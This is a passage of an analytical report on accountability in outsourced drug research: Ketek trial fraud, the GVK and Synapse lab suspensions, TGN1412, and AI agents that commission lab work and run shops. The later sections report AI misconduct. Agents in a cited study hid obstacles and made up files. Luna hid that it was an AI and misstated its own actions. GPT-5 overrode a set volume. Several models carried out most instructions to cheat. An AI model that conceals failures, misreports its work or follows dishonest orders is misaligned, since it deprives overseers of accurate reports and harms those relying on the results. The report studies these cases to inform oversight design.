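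PPD, like Aventis, could have alerted FDA. Its chief executive, Fred Eshelman, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the contract gave PPD no authority to remove a doctor from the study or report one to FDA. When pressed, he accepted that, apart from that, only the confidentiality terms might have stopped PPD from calling FDA. PPD did phone FDA, without giving names, to ask for guidance about a different doctor in the study, but Eshelman said it never got a reply.

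Ann Marie Cisneros, the PPD monitor who visited the clinic in February, went outside her chain of command and phoned Copernicus, the company serving as the study's ethics board. Copernicus, which earned $375,000 from the study, was responsible for protecting the participants. An employee typed up a note of the call, but it never reached the board, and the company said nobody opened the file until January 2008. Copernicus also received 83 of the memos to file, three months after the clinic had finished its part in the study, but did not read them because its policy then was not to review such reports. Its founder, Sharon Hill Price, pointed out that Aventis and PPD had sent the memos and so already knew what was in them.

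No witness could say who had chosen Kirkman Campbell. Paul Chew, head of US research at Sanofi-Aventis, believed PPD was responsible for selecting doctors. Eshelman recalled that the two companies had merged their lists, but did not know which list her name came from.

### How FDA used the Ketek data, and who answered for them

Aventis submitted the study in July 2002. That October an FDA inspector made a routine visit to Kirkman Campbell's clinic, and the agency began a criminal investigation. Kirkman Campbell pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud. *'PPD knew about Ketek clinical trial fraud'* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2007) reports that the court sentenced her to 57 months in prison, fined her $557,251 and ordered her to pay Aventis $925,774. The court therefore treated Aventis as her victim. Cisneros disputed this before Congress: "I knew it, PPD knew it, and Aventis knew it."

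FDA's advisers met again in January 2003 and considered the study without hearing about the fraud. The agency inspected eight of the clinics and judged the data from four of them unreliable. *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office, quotes an internal FDA memo of March 25, 2004, that reported "multiple instances of fraud" and said nobody could be confident in the data from any of the clinics. FDA approved Ketek a week later. It said it had disregarded Study 3014, and it relied heavily on reports of side effects from countries where the drug was already on sale. Such reports miss many cases, as the heparin investigators also found.

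The FDA nevertheless went on to cite Study 3014 as one of three main sources of evidence about Ketek's safety. Its commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, later told Congress that the agency's website was wrong, according to FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach Defends Agency Decisions Before House Subcommittee*.

In *The FDA and the Case of Ketek*, a 2007 article in The New England Journal of Medicine, David Ross, who had been the drug's primary reviewer at FDA, criticized the agency for accepting fraudulent safety data. He noted that doctors had linked Ketek to dozens of cases of severe liver injury. FDA had just withdrawn approval for two of the drug's three uses, bronchitis and sinusitis. Sanofi-Aventis' *Ketek (telithromycin) Dear Healthcare Professional Letter* (2007) told doctors that the benefits no longer justified the risks for those conditions.

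An honest study might not have prevented the injuries. About 12,000 of the patients were supposed to take Ketek. If the drug caused liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there would still have been about a 30 percent chance of no cases in a flawless study of that size. But the fraud wasted the one study designed to look for such problems before the drug went on sale.

Sanofi-Aventis maintained that Aventis had acted in good faith. Chew said the company had investigated its suspicions but could not confirm fraud, partly because it did not speak to patients, whom FDA's investigators later interviewed. He wished Aventis had called FDA anyway, and said that Sanofi-Aventis now capped enrolment at each clinic and sent monitors soon after the first patients joined. In the company's favour, the study moved so fast that all 407 patients had enrolled by the time Cisneros arrived, so acting on her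 warnings could not have kept them out. But Aventis had another four months to leave their data out of its submission.

Aventis kept the data in because it looked for proof of fraud when it should have asked whether the data were reliable. The study director told Douglas Loveland, an FDA criminal investigator, that the data would go to the agency unless there was reasonable proof of fraud. Loveland replied that FDA wants reliable data, and that data can be too sloppy to rely on even if nobody lied. Aventis had plenty of evidence of sloppiness. It audited only 10 of the 1,800 clinics and found significant problems at all 10. Chew said, correctly, that these clinics were not a representative sample, because Aventis had picked the ones with the most patients. But having more patients also meant that they affected the results more than most clinics did.

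Loveland concluded that Aventis should have known, but that he could not prove to a jury that it did. The company had an answer to each allegation, though the answers were unconvincing when taken together. Federal prosecutors declined the case, reasoning that a conviction was highly unlikely because FDA had approved Ketek without relying on the study. FDA's decision to disregard the bad data thus helped protect the company that had submitted them. Another FDA agent, Robert West, had urged the agency in 2003 to look into what Aventis knew, but it did not open an investigation of the company until March 2006. The five-year limit on prosecution ran out in July 2007, and FDA sent its warning letter that October.

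Under the strict definition, there was no accountability gap. Aventis could have kept the data out of its submission, and FDA had authority over the company. In practice, only one person, a doctor in Alabama, went to prison, and FDA was so slow to bar her from research that she was still eligible to run trials while in prison.

### GVK and Synapse: one laboratory behind hundreds of medicines

Study 3014 had one sponsor, but many CROs run small, standard studies for dozens of sponsors at once, so a fault at one of these firms can affect many sponsors. Makers of generic drugs are particularly exposed. To sell a copy of an existing medicine, they usually need a bioequivalence study, in which a small group of volunteers take the copy and the original, and researchers check that similar amounts of the drug reach the blood at a similar rate. A few laboratories, many of them in India, run these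 studies for much of the industry.

French inspectors visited one contract research organization, GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, in May 2014. They examined nine studies, dating back to 2008, and reported falsified electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in all nine. The traces appeared to come from one person instead of the various volunteers, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *GVK is 'respectful' of EMA recommendation and is working with customers* (2015). The French agency alleged that at least 10 employees were involved.

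An electrocardiogram does not measure how much drug is in the blood, so the false traces did not show that any of the generics failed to match the original. But if staff had faked one kind of record for years, regulators had little reason to trust the others. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg soon suspended 25 generics, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that GVK had tested, according to GaBI Online's *EMA recommends suspending generics from GVK Bio* (2015). (A 5 mg and a 10 mg tablet of the same drug count separately.)

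The companies that had hired GVK could keep a product on the market if they had adequate data from elsewhere. EMA's *GVK Biosciences* (2015) reports that about 300 forms and strengths of medicines stayed on the market for this reason, while the agency recommended suspending around 700. After some companies asked for a re-examination, the agency removed one product from the suspension list, a 5 mg blood pressure tablet called Bivolet. National authorities could keep a medicine available if patients had no good alternative, but its maker then had 12 months to supply new data. The agency found no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed anyone or failed to work.

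Less than a decade later, in a similar case, Spanish inspectors raised concerns about Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, and EMA opened a review in July 2023. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024) cites irregularities in the study data and inadequate documentation and computer systems. This is vaguer than the French description of GVK, and it leaves open how much was fraud and how much was poor record-keeping. The distinction made little difference to the regulator, a point Loveland had also made about Aventis.

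Synapse had tested more than 400 medicines for companies in the EU, according to *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*. Some had enough other data to stay on sale. In December 2023, EMA recommended suspending or refusing the rest, and it confirmed this in March 2024 after several companies asked it to reconsider. On May 24, the European Commission asked member states to carry out the suspensions. The suspensions would probably worsen an existing shortage of generics, according to the Swiss Times' *Drug shortages* (2024). EMA has also recommended suspending several generics that a third Indian CRO tested, according to its *Synchron Research Service*.

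In both of the larger cases, the companies that had bought the studies bore the immediate penalty, because they held the permission to sell the medicines. This was harsh on those that had bought a study in good faith, but the alternative was to leave medicines on sale without reliable evidence that they matched the originals. The penalty also gave other companies a reason to check their laboratories more carefully. A GVK customer could, for example, have compared its own volunteers' heart traces. It would have had more trouble discovering the same problem in other companies' GVK studies, which inspectors could ask for but it had no right to see.

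### TGN1412: no clear culprit and no solvent sponsor

On March 13, 2006, at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate certain immune cells. Within hours, all six were critically ill as their immune systems attacked their own organs. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Two other volunteers received a placebo and were unharmed. The trial did not involve false data.

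Three companies had divided the work, and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) investigated each of them. It published its conclusions in spring 2006.

| Company | Role | What the MHRA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| TeGenero, a small German biotechnology company | Sponsor, which developed the antibody and commissioned the trial | No deficiencies in its animal studies and no sign that it had hidden any results |
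| Boehringer Ingelheim | Manufacturer | No manufacturing error or contamination that could explain the reactions |
| Parexel, a CRO | Ran the research unit and gave the doses | The men received the correct dose. There were some lapses in procedure, but they did not cause the reactions |

The MHRA concluded that the most likely cause was a biological effect in humans that the animal studies had not predicted. The men's dose was about 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. This finding largely cleared the three companies and the MHRA itself, which had approved the trial.

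TeGenero, Parexel or the MHRA could have limited the harm without predicting the reaction, by insisting on a longer wait after the first dose. Parexel's staff dosed the men about 10 minutes apart, as the trial plan allowed, so all six had received the drug before it was clear how ill the first one was. Waiting a few hours would probably have spared most of them. An expert group set up by the British government under the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended that future trials of such drugs begin with one person and leave time to watch for a reaction.

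Who would compensate the volunteers was a separate question. TeGenero had little besides this one drug, and it filed for insolvency in July 2006. Its insurance reportedly covered a total of about £2 million for all the volunteers, and their lawyers feared that this would fall far short if the men developed long-term illnesses. Boehringer Ingelheim had plenty of money, but the MHRA had found nothing wrong with its work. The lawyers therefore pursued Parexel for damages, although it could say that it had followed a plan TeGenero had written and the MHRA had approved. The claims ended in private settlements.

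In the heparin case, investigators never identified the people who caused the harm. In this case, everyone knew which company had developed the drug, but it was insolvent within four months. If Parexel had also been a small company, the men might have had nobody left to sue.

### Why the checks on research failed

A warning can fail to reach the regulator even when everyone follows the contract. PPD's contract required it to report problems to Aventis, which it did, and left contact with FDA to Aventis. This division prevents confusion when the sponsor wants to hear about problems. When the sponsor would rather not, the CRO can't act on the evidence it has seen, and the decision is left to a company with a drug to sell. PPD could regard its job as done once it had passed on the warning. A contract could avoid this by allowing the CRO to go to the regulator if the sponsor does not resolve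 a serious concern by a set date. A CRO that depends on repeat business might still hesitate to use such a clause, but it could no longer say that it lacked the authority.

The ethics board was supposed to provide a channel that bypassed the sponsor, but the sponsor was paying for the board too. Money probably doesn't explain the misfiled phone note, which looks like an ordinary mistake. The policy of not reading reports of rule-breaking is harder to excuse, because it made the board depend on the companies it was meant to check.

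Paperwork can also replace a remedy. A manufacturer that finds a bad batch can discard it and make another, but by the time a monitor finds a problem in a trial, it is usually too late to collect good data, especially when the treatment lasts 5 or 10 days. Almost the only options left are to discard the patient's data or write a memo, and the memo costs much less. The memos later helped Aventis because it could cite them in response to each allegation.

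A shared contractor creates a different weakness. If dozens of generics companies and their regulators all rely on a laboratory's own records, the fact that they accept its studies is not independent evidence that it is reliable. Each company may have made a sensible decision to trust a laboratory that others used and regulators had accepted, but together they left hundreds of medicines dependent on one firm's honesty. Using a second laboratory would protect a sponsor, but a company selling cheap generics would understandably decline to pay for another study.

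Finally, making the sponsor answer for its contractors works only if the sponsor has something to lose. Aventis could have paid a large fine, and the generics companies could lose their sales. A virtual sponsor with five employees and one experimental drug may be worth almost nothing after a disaster, when it would have to pay. Its insurance then sets the limit on compensation, so the policy should be checked for adequate coverage before the first volunteer receives a dose.

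## What changes when an AI agent places the orders

People placed the orders in all the failures described so far. Some knew very little about what they were buying, but investigators could ask them afterwards what they had wanted and why. When an AI agent takes over the ordering, the laboratories, brokers and factories remain. The agent replaces the project managers who stood between those firms and the sponsor, though so far only for part of their work.

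### From a goal to the next order

Suppose the migraine tablets soften in humid weather and someone at the sponsor asks a coordinating agent to fix the problem. That person has to remember to mention everything else that matters, such as an ingredient the company has promised not to use. People have generally also chosen which ideas to pursue. *Eye on AI*, from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), describes how Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist suggested drugs to test for a type of leukaemia and FutureHouse's Robin did the same for an eye disease. In both projects, human experts decided which suggestions went to the laboratory.

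The agent then divides the goal into tasks. It might ask a laboratory to measure how much water the tablets absorb, and a manufacturer to try three coatings. It also has to choose the firms. In most existing systems, people have drawn up the list of suppliers, much as a quality unit would for a human buyer, but an agent with a web browser and a payment card can find and pay firms that aren't on a list.

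Each firm needs a precise specification. A laboratory cannot carry out an instruction to store tablets "somewhere damp", and nobody could later hold the laboratory to such an instruction. Robin's developers conceded that it could not yet write protocols as precisely as a laboratory needs.

The agent then places the order and pays. Agents already spend money fairly well on software tasks. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a test in which agents received $10, $50 or $200 to buy computing time and data for 21 machine-learning tasks. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, raised its average score by 45.4 points with $10 and 58.8 with $200, compared with 56 and 66.1 points for a human researcher. But computing time is easy to buy because it is much the same from any supplier.

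The agent uses the data a contractor sends back to write the next order. If it hits an obstacle, it may not admit it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models as subordinates on tasks with obstacles. The models typically concealed the failure. They guessed results, ran simulations nobody had asked for, swapped in other sources or made up files, and instructions to stop had only a limited effect. A coordinating agent that could not open a certificate of analysis might therefore fill in plausible numbers, and the next contractor would have no way of knowing that they didn't come from a laboratory.

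Some companies build in a pause at this point. Ashu Singhal, president of Benchling, which sells software for laboratory records, described a "gated loop" to R&D World. The AI designs the method and drafts the notebook entry, waits while a person does the bench work, and resumes when the data come back. Singhal compares this to a coding agent waiting for software tests to finish. The comparison is imperfect because a person at a bench may change an experiment to make it work, while a test program runs exactly what it receives.

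### GPT-5 and the robots in Boston

The best-documented case of an AI model directing laboratory work is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories. GPT-5, released in August 2025, designed experiments, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston carried them out. The aim was to lower the cost of a method that makes a protein without living cells, by mixing DNA and nutrients with the contents of broken-up bacteria. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the cost fell to $422 a gram, 40 percent below the previous benchmark of $698.

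GPT-5 designed plates with hundreds of tiny wells, using four wells for each of the 78 recipes on a plate. A program checked every design against rules about layout, controls, available ingredients and permitted volumes, and other software translated it into instructions for the robots. The test protein glows green, so the robots could measure the yield by its brightness. They sent the figures back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed more plates.

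The project tested more than 36,000 recipes in six months. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives the time as two months, but those two months covered only the last three of the six rounds.

OpenAI advertised the result as evidence that models can connect directly to laboratory automation, run experiments at scale and decide what to do next. The paper also describes how much people did. Ginkgo staff wrote every robot protocol, made the bacterial extract, prepared the solutions and loaded the machines. When GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, they bought the ones they could find. They also chose the project's subcontractor, Genewiz, which produced DNA in bulk. Of the paper's 52 authors, 46 are from Ginkgo.

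It is hard to divide the credit for these results, and it would have been equally hard to divide the blame if one of the recipes had harmed somebody. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff improved the extract and changed the DNA, and the team gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper that described the previous benchmark. Yields then jumped, but nobody can say how much each change contributed. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand. The benchmark also came from tubes, so the comparison is fair, but in the robots' plates the same recipe produced about a tenth as much protein, probably because less oxygen reached it. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) also argued that AI was not solely responsible for the gains.

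### The negative water

Each well was supposed to hold 20 microlitres. Extract, DNA and a standard buffer took up 9, which left 11 for everything GPT-5 could vary. After the team offered it new ingredients, GPT-5 tried to fit in as many as possible. According to Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, it "set the amount of water to something negative". Scientific American reports that Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume.

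Smith and colleagues describe what is presumably the same incident differently. They say GPT-5 tried to override the fixed amount of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the total exceeded 20 microlitres. They count this among the flaws they found after the plates had run, and they added a rule to prevent a repeat. The robots routinely add buffer to every well, so the excess could have arisen without anyone deciding anything.

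These accounts disagree about which ingredient GPT-5 changed and whether a person knew about the change before the run, though they may be about different plates. Although the people involved worked closely together and the project recorded far more than most, it is still unclear who decided to exceed the specified volume, or whether anyone did.

The wells contained nothing dangerous, and running the plate was sensible. The same adjustment would matter much more in a drug, because extra volume dilutes the other ingredients. At 22 microlitres instead of 20, the concentration of each is about 9 percent lower, which in an eye drop could mean too little preservative. An impossible order is also a sign that the agent has misunderstood something, and a technician who makes the order workable without telling anyone hides that sign. If an order is dangerous, the person who finds a way to carry it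 out may be the last one who could have refused.

If the technician doesn't report the change, the records will also be wrong. The agent will attribute the result to the recipe it wrote, which nobody made, and base its next order on that recipe. FDA's hypothetical manufacturer created the same problem by leaving reclaimed powder out of its batch records. The team initially sent GPT-5 little more than the yields. From the fourth round, it also sent ingredient lot numbers, dispensing errors and actual incubation times, which could stretch from the planned 20 hours to 30 when the laboratory was busy.

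A technician who sent back every odd request would be a nuisance, but removing technicians can let mistakes through. On another plate, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand, so each well received only glucose and ribose. The design passed the automatic checks and the robots ran it, but it made no protein. Somebody filling the wells by hand would probably have wondered why they contained only sugar. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates, though that count excludes any flaws nobody noticed.

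### What an agent can order now

Ginkgo opened its Cloud Lab to outside researchers on March 2, 2026, with prices starting at $39 a run. Scientific American's coverage of the service doesn't include how many runs customers have ordered or how many of those orders came from AI agents.

Benchling introduced direct ordering in 2026. Its announcement, *Direct ordering for experiments and data*, describes a scientist designing antibodies, checking that a supplier can make them, placing the order and later receiving results linked to the designs. Only Adaptyv's services and Twist Bioscience's gene fragments were available at the time, in early access, with Ginkgo to follow later that year. The system makes ordering faster, but a scientist still fills in each order and confirms it before it leaves the system. Benchling's AI agents help to interpret the results.

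Petrichor, a start-up, wants to remove that person. It advertises a biology laboratory "built for AI labs" and their models. A model could describe an experiment in plain language and receive the data without anyone relaying messages. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described Petrichor's aims in November 2026 but cited no completed experiments.

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for work outside the laboratory, such as inspecting a shopfront or collecting a package. The customer states the task and the proof required, an agent can pick the worker, and the site holds the payment until the customer approves the proof. In December 2026 the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile shows only that somebody signed up, and the front page doesn't give the number of completed tasks. The proof also has the usual weakness of an attestation, since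 a photograph of a package doesn't show what is inside.

Laboratories have been slow to see the benefits of AI. R&D World cites a survey by the nonprofit Pistoia Alliance in which only 1 percent of life science professionals reported that AI was valuable in laboratory work.

### Shops run by agents

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, lets agents run small businesses to see what goes wrong, starting with vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. These are among the few published figures for business that agents have actually done. An agent that ran an early shop at Anthropic priced items below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and gave away a tungsten cube. Anthropic found that the agent did not reliably learn from such mistakes.

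In 2026 the company opened Andon Market in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the shop has not made a profit and describes how Luna ran it. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them out in the shop. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because of a location menu. When two doctors came to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not take their money because nobody had authorized it. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

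Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Andon Labs on its café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change mistaken orders. Willison considers such experiments unethical because they waste the time of people who never agreed to take part.

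The baristas caught the mistake because they could see the kitchen, while the egg supplier saw only an ordinary order for eggs. A contract laboratory, like the supplier, usually sees only the order, so a mistaken request for a solvent or a stability test would look like any other.

Luna didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI, on the grounds that saying so would "likely deter good applicants". The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna also made false statements about what it had done in the shop.

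According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers". People still intervened when an Andon Market employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, so Andon Labs told it to look the policy up. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs also formally employs the workers, so they know whom to sue.

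The table compares who did what in Boston and San Francisco.

| Step | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Luna at Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | People | People |
| Division into tasks | People fixed the workflow, and GPT-5 chose what to test | Luna |
| Choice of supplier | People | Luna |
| Specification | GPT-5 wrote the recipes and people wrote the protocols | Luna |
| Order and payment | People | Luna, with a company card |
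| Physical work | Robots, with people preparing and loading materials | People |
| Next order | GPT-5, using ingredients that people had bought | Luna |

GPT-5 had much less freedom than Luna and made far fewer documented mistakes. The tasks were too different to prove that the limits on GPT-5 were the reason, but the automatic checks rejected some faulty designs before the robots ran them.

### Who takes the punishment

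A sponsor that delegates to an agent may escape some of the blame if things go wrong, or may expect to. Economists have used games played for money to test whether delegating shifts blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly, giving each player 5, or unfairly, giving A and B 9 each and the other two 1 each. A could also let B decide. One of the two losing players could then give up a point to take up to 7 points away from the others.

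When A chose the unfair split, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose it, A lost only 1.31 and B lost 3.96. The players seemed to anticipate this. The share of As who delegated was 17 percent without punishment and 56 percent with it. In a version with ten rounds, punishers did not become harsher on delegators, and delegation became more common.

The economists also proposed a measure of responsibility that divides blame among the players in proportion to how much each raised the chance of the unfair split. In the main game, 17 percent of As chose that split themselves, 56 percent delegated, and 40 percent of the Bs who then had to decide chose the unfair split. The initial chance was therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 0.39. Delegating raised it to 0.40, and B's unfair choice raised it to 1. If the punishers expected this behaviour, A's share of the blame was about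 1 percent, but A received a quarter of the two players' punishment. The measure still predicted punishment across the experiments better than explanations based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions.

Under this measure, a sponsor bears little blame if it hires an ordinary laboratory and much more if it hires one known for faking results. This is close to Thompson's view that people are responsible for what they should have known was probable.

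An AI agent could be more like player B, who absorbs the blame, or more like a tool. In another version of the game, A could let a computerized die decide. If the die chose the unfair split, A lost 2.98 points, more than after delegating to a person but about a third less than after choosing the split directly. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested a more capable machine. Its 149 participants solved puzzles that determined someone else's pay, and could use answers from another person or an equally accurate algorithm instead of their own. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the delegator's pay.

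When the result was bad, people who had relied on the algorithm received 12.96 units on average, compared with 8.53 for those in the same group who had failed by themselves. Delegating to a person made almost no difference (8.26 against 7.29). This evidence is fairly weak, because the difference for the algorithm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041) and the paper does not directly test whether it was larger than the difference for people. By contrast, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which observers held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, but punished them no differently.

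Regulators do not necessarily assign blame the way students do. European regulators made the sponsors bear the loss when GVK's studies proved unreliable, and the FDA did not let EzriCare shift the blame to its factory. The Ketek case looks more like the Zurich game, because the doctor went to prison and the court treated the company that had relied on her as a victim. These experiments are better evidence of what executives may hope for, and of how juries or customers may react, than of where the law puts the blame.

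### Dishonest orders

Delegation also changes what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people in the United States reported ten die rolls and earned a cent per pip, so they earned the most by reporting a six every time. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. Others told a simple program how to report. About 75 percent were honest when they had to state which number to report for each roll, about half when they picked example data to train the program, and about 15 percent when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The study had 597 participants, and a second one with 801, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

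The figure for the dial is strict, because anyone who moved the dial even slightly away from full accuracy was counted as cheating. It still suggests that people are more willing to request dishonesty when they don't have to spell it out. For example, a sponsor is unlikely to tell an agent to fake a test, but might well tell it that the batch must pass by Friday.

In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as sponsors do when they instruct agents. Only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and they asked for no more of it from machines than from people. But the machines complied more often than people did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 percent. Köbis and colleagues also gave the instructions to 975 people and paid them to comply, but about half of those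 told to cheat as much as possible refused.

The same team repeated the comparison with a tax game in which cheating cost the Red Cross money. The models complied with roughly 60 percent of requests for full cheating, still well above the rate for people. An explicit ban on the specific dishonest act, added at the end of the user's instruction, worked best, while general reminders about fairness worked less well. This suggests that a sponsor should write something like "never report a test that nobody ran" into each order instead of relying on the model's general principles.

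These models are now old. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) measured cheating by seven newer models in 420 teams, where one teammate sent an honest message, a dishonest one or none. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45 percent of the time with an honest teammate and 98 percent with a dishonest one. The study tested the influence of teammates instead of instructions from a person, so it did not replicate Köbis's experiments. But the models differed so much that a single figure for "AI" seems rather meaningless, and choosing a model is therefore part of choosing a contractor.

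Die rolls leave out much of what matters in contracting. The participants were strangers playing for cents, with no employer, licence or reputation to protect. Those pressures can make people either more or less likely to comply. A laboratory manager might refuse to falsify a result for fear of prison, or agree because the sponsor provides half the laboratory's income. Employees at Emergent removed warning tags before an FDA tour, so people with salaries may be more obedient than the volunteers were. The exact percentages therefore probably don't apply to contracting. The more useful finding is that each human intermediary might refuse, and that some models are much less likely to.

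### Faster orders and a single plan

Scientific American reports that GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse results and propose new experiments. In the final round, the robots tested 7,809 of its recipes. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. At that pace, people can check the rules and a sample of the orders but not every order, and rules catch only the mistakes that someone anticipated.

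An agent can also deal with many more suppliers, since writing to ten laboratories takes it barely more effort than writing to one. It doesn't reduce the work of evaluating them as much, because testing a new supplier's first batches still takes people, equipment and time. A sponsor could easily end up using suppliers it has never checked. It could also have the agent send duplicate samples to a second laboratory, which might have exposed some false results in the earlier cases, but it would have to pay for both tests.

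Informal judgement is harder to replace. Ann Marie Cisneros worried about the Ketek study after visiting the doctor's clinic, and a good project manager may notice that a supplier has become oddly slow to return calls. An agent that reads only the final data file will miss such signs. The loss is easy to exaggerate, because people at Emergent, Aventis and Baxter noticed many problems and carried on anyway. An agent has no bonus that depends on the shipment, although an instruction to meet the deadline no matter what could have much the same effect.

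The most promising change is that one party could know the whole plan. In Panama, each trader saw only its own purchase and sale. An agent with all the paperwork could have noticed identical test results under three companies' names. In the Ketek case, nobody could tell Congress who had chosen the doctor at the centre of the fraud. An agent's records might show which supplier it chose and when. Keeping those records usable is a separate problem. Luna, for example, lost track of a policy it had written itself.

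The plan may also be less unified than it looks. Fortune describes Andon Labs' system as a lead agent with separate sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics, so Thompson's problem of many hands can reappear inside the software. Each contractor may also know less about the project than before. Ginkgo's staff knew the experiment's purpose, which helped them judge whether a strange plate was worth running. If an agent divides a project among a dozen laboratories that have no contact with one another, the people doing the physical work may not know what they are helping to make, and so may have no reason to object.

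## Tracing a physical result back to the instruction that caused it

When a drug harms someone, an investigator starts with a bottle or a laboratory result and works backwards. If an AI agent commissioned the work, the investigator has to continue past the factory and the drum of raw material to the agent's order, and then to the person who gave the agent its goal.

### What a complete trace contains

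Suppose the new coating on the migraine tablets contains a harmful impurity. The table lists what an investigator would need to know and shows how much of it US rules already require drug firms to record.

| What the investigator needs | In the migraine example | What US drug rules already require |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorized the goal | The manager who asked for a tablet that survives humid weather | The quality unit's approval of specifications and procedures, but not the request behind them |
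| Which agent gave which order | The purchasing agent that ordered the coating polymer, and the document it relied on | Ordinary purchasing records, which need not explain the choice |
| Who did the work | The operators who mixed and applied the coating | The people who performed and checked each significant step |
| With which materials | The polymer's batch number and maker | The supplier's name, plus its batch number and the original maker if the firm knows them |
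| What was measured | The impurity test, with its raw data, method and instrument | Complete data from the laboratory's tests |

The rule on materials has a weakness, because a manufacturer that doesn't know who made its polymer can omit the maker's name and still comply.

The most ambitious US tracing law, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, covers only the end of the chain. It requires every package of most prescription drugs to carry a product code, serial number, batch number and expiry date in machine-readable form. Each time a package changes hands, the seller must pass these details to the buyer. Congress required sellers to do this electronically for individual packages by November 2023, and FDA then gave various kinds of firm more time. An investigator can trace a suspect package back through its owners to the company that made or repackaged it.

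That trail starts at the finished product, so it would lead from a vial of heparin to Baxter, but the adulterant probably entered the chain several firms earlier. The trail also ends at the pharmacy or hospital because the Act does not cover dispensing to a patient, so it would not add a batch number to a report of a patient's death. The Act does not cover non-prescription products such as EzriCare's eye drops.

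An agent's records could cover the steps this law leaves out between the instruction and the finished product, but they need to separate what the agent ordered from what happened. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software for an automated battery laboratory at the University of Michigan and gives examples of orders that are less exact than they look. "Incubate for 24 hours" could mean 24 hours from the command or from when the incubator settles at the right temperature, and one manual recommends allowing at least two hours for it to settle. If the connection to an instrument fails, the software may be unable to determine whether the instrument carried out all, part or none of a command.

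### Identity, permission and signed records

An investigator can attribute an order to an agent only if nobody else could have sent it in the agent's name. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would give every agent and person in a chain an identifier and have them digitally sign all their messages. To sign a message, the sender uses a secret key to compute a code from it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the message. If someone changes even one digit of the message, the code no longer fits.

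The sponsor also has to define what the agent may do. The manager might allow the coordinating agent to spend $20,000 at approved suppliers. If that agent passes the purchasing to a second agent, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the first agent grant only the permissions the task requires, perhaps $2,000 for one polymer from two named firms. This limits the damage that a faulty or hijacked agent can do. An investigator can also use a record of these permissions to trace the purchase back to the manager.

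Parts of such a system already exist. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) lists a Google protocol that ties an agent's payments to what its user authorized, and services from Visa and Mastercard that confirm an agent's identity and authorization at checkout. It points out that an agent can have valid permission, pay an honest merchant, receive exactly what it ordered and still harm its user by ordering the wrong thing. The paper promotes its own protocol as the remedy, but the point holds regardless, since proof that the purchasing agent was allowed to buy a polymer doesn't show that it chose a suitable one.

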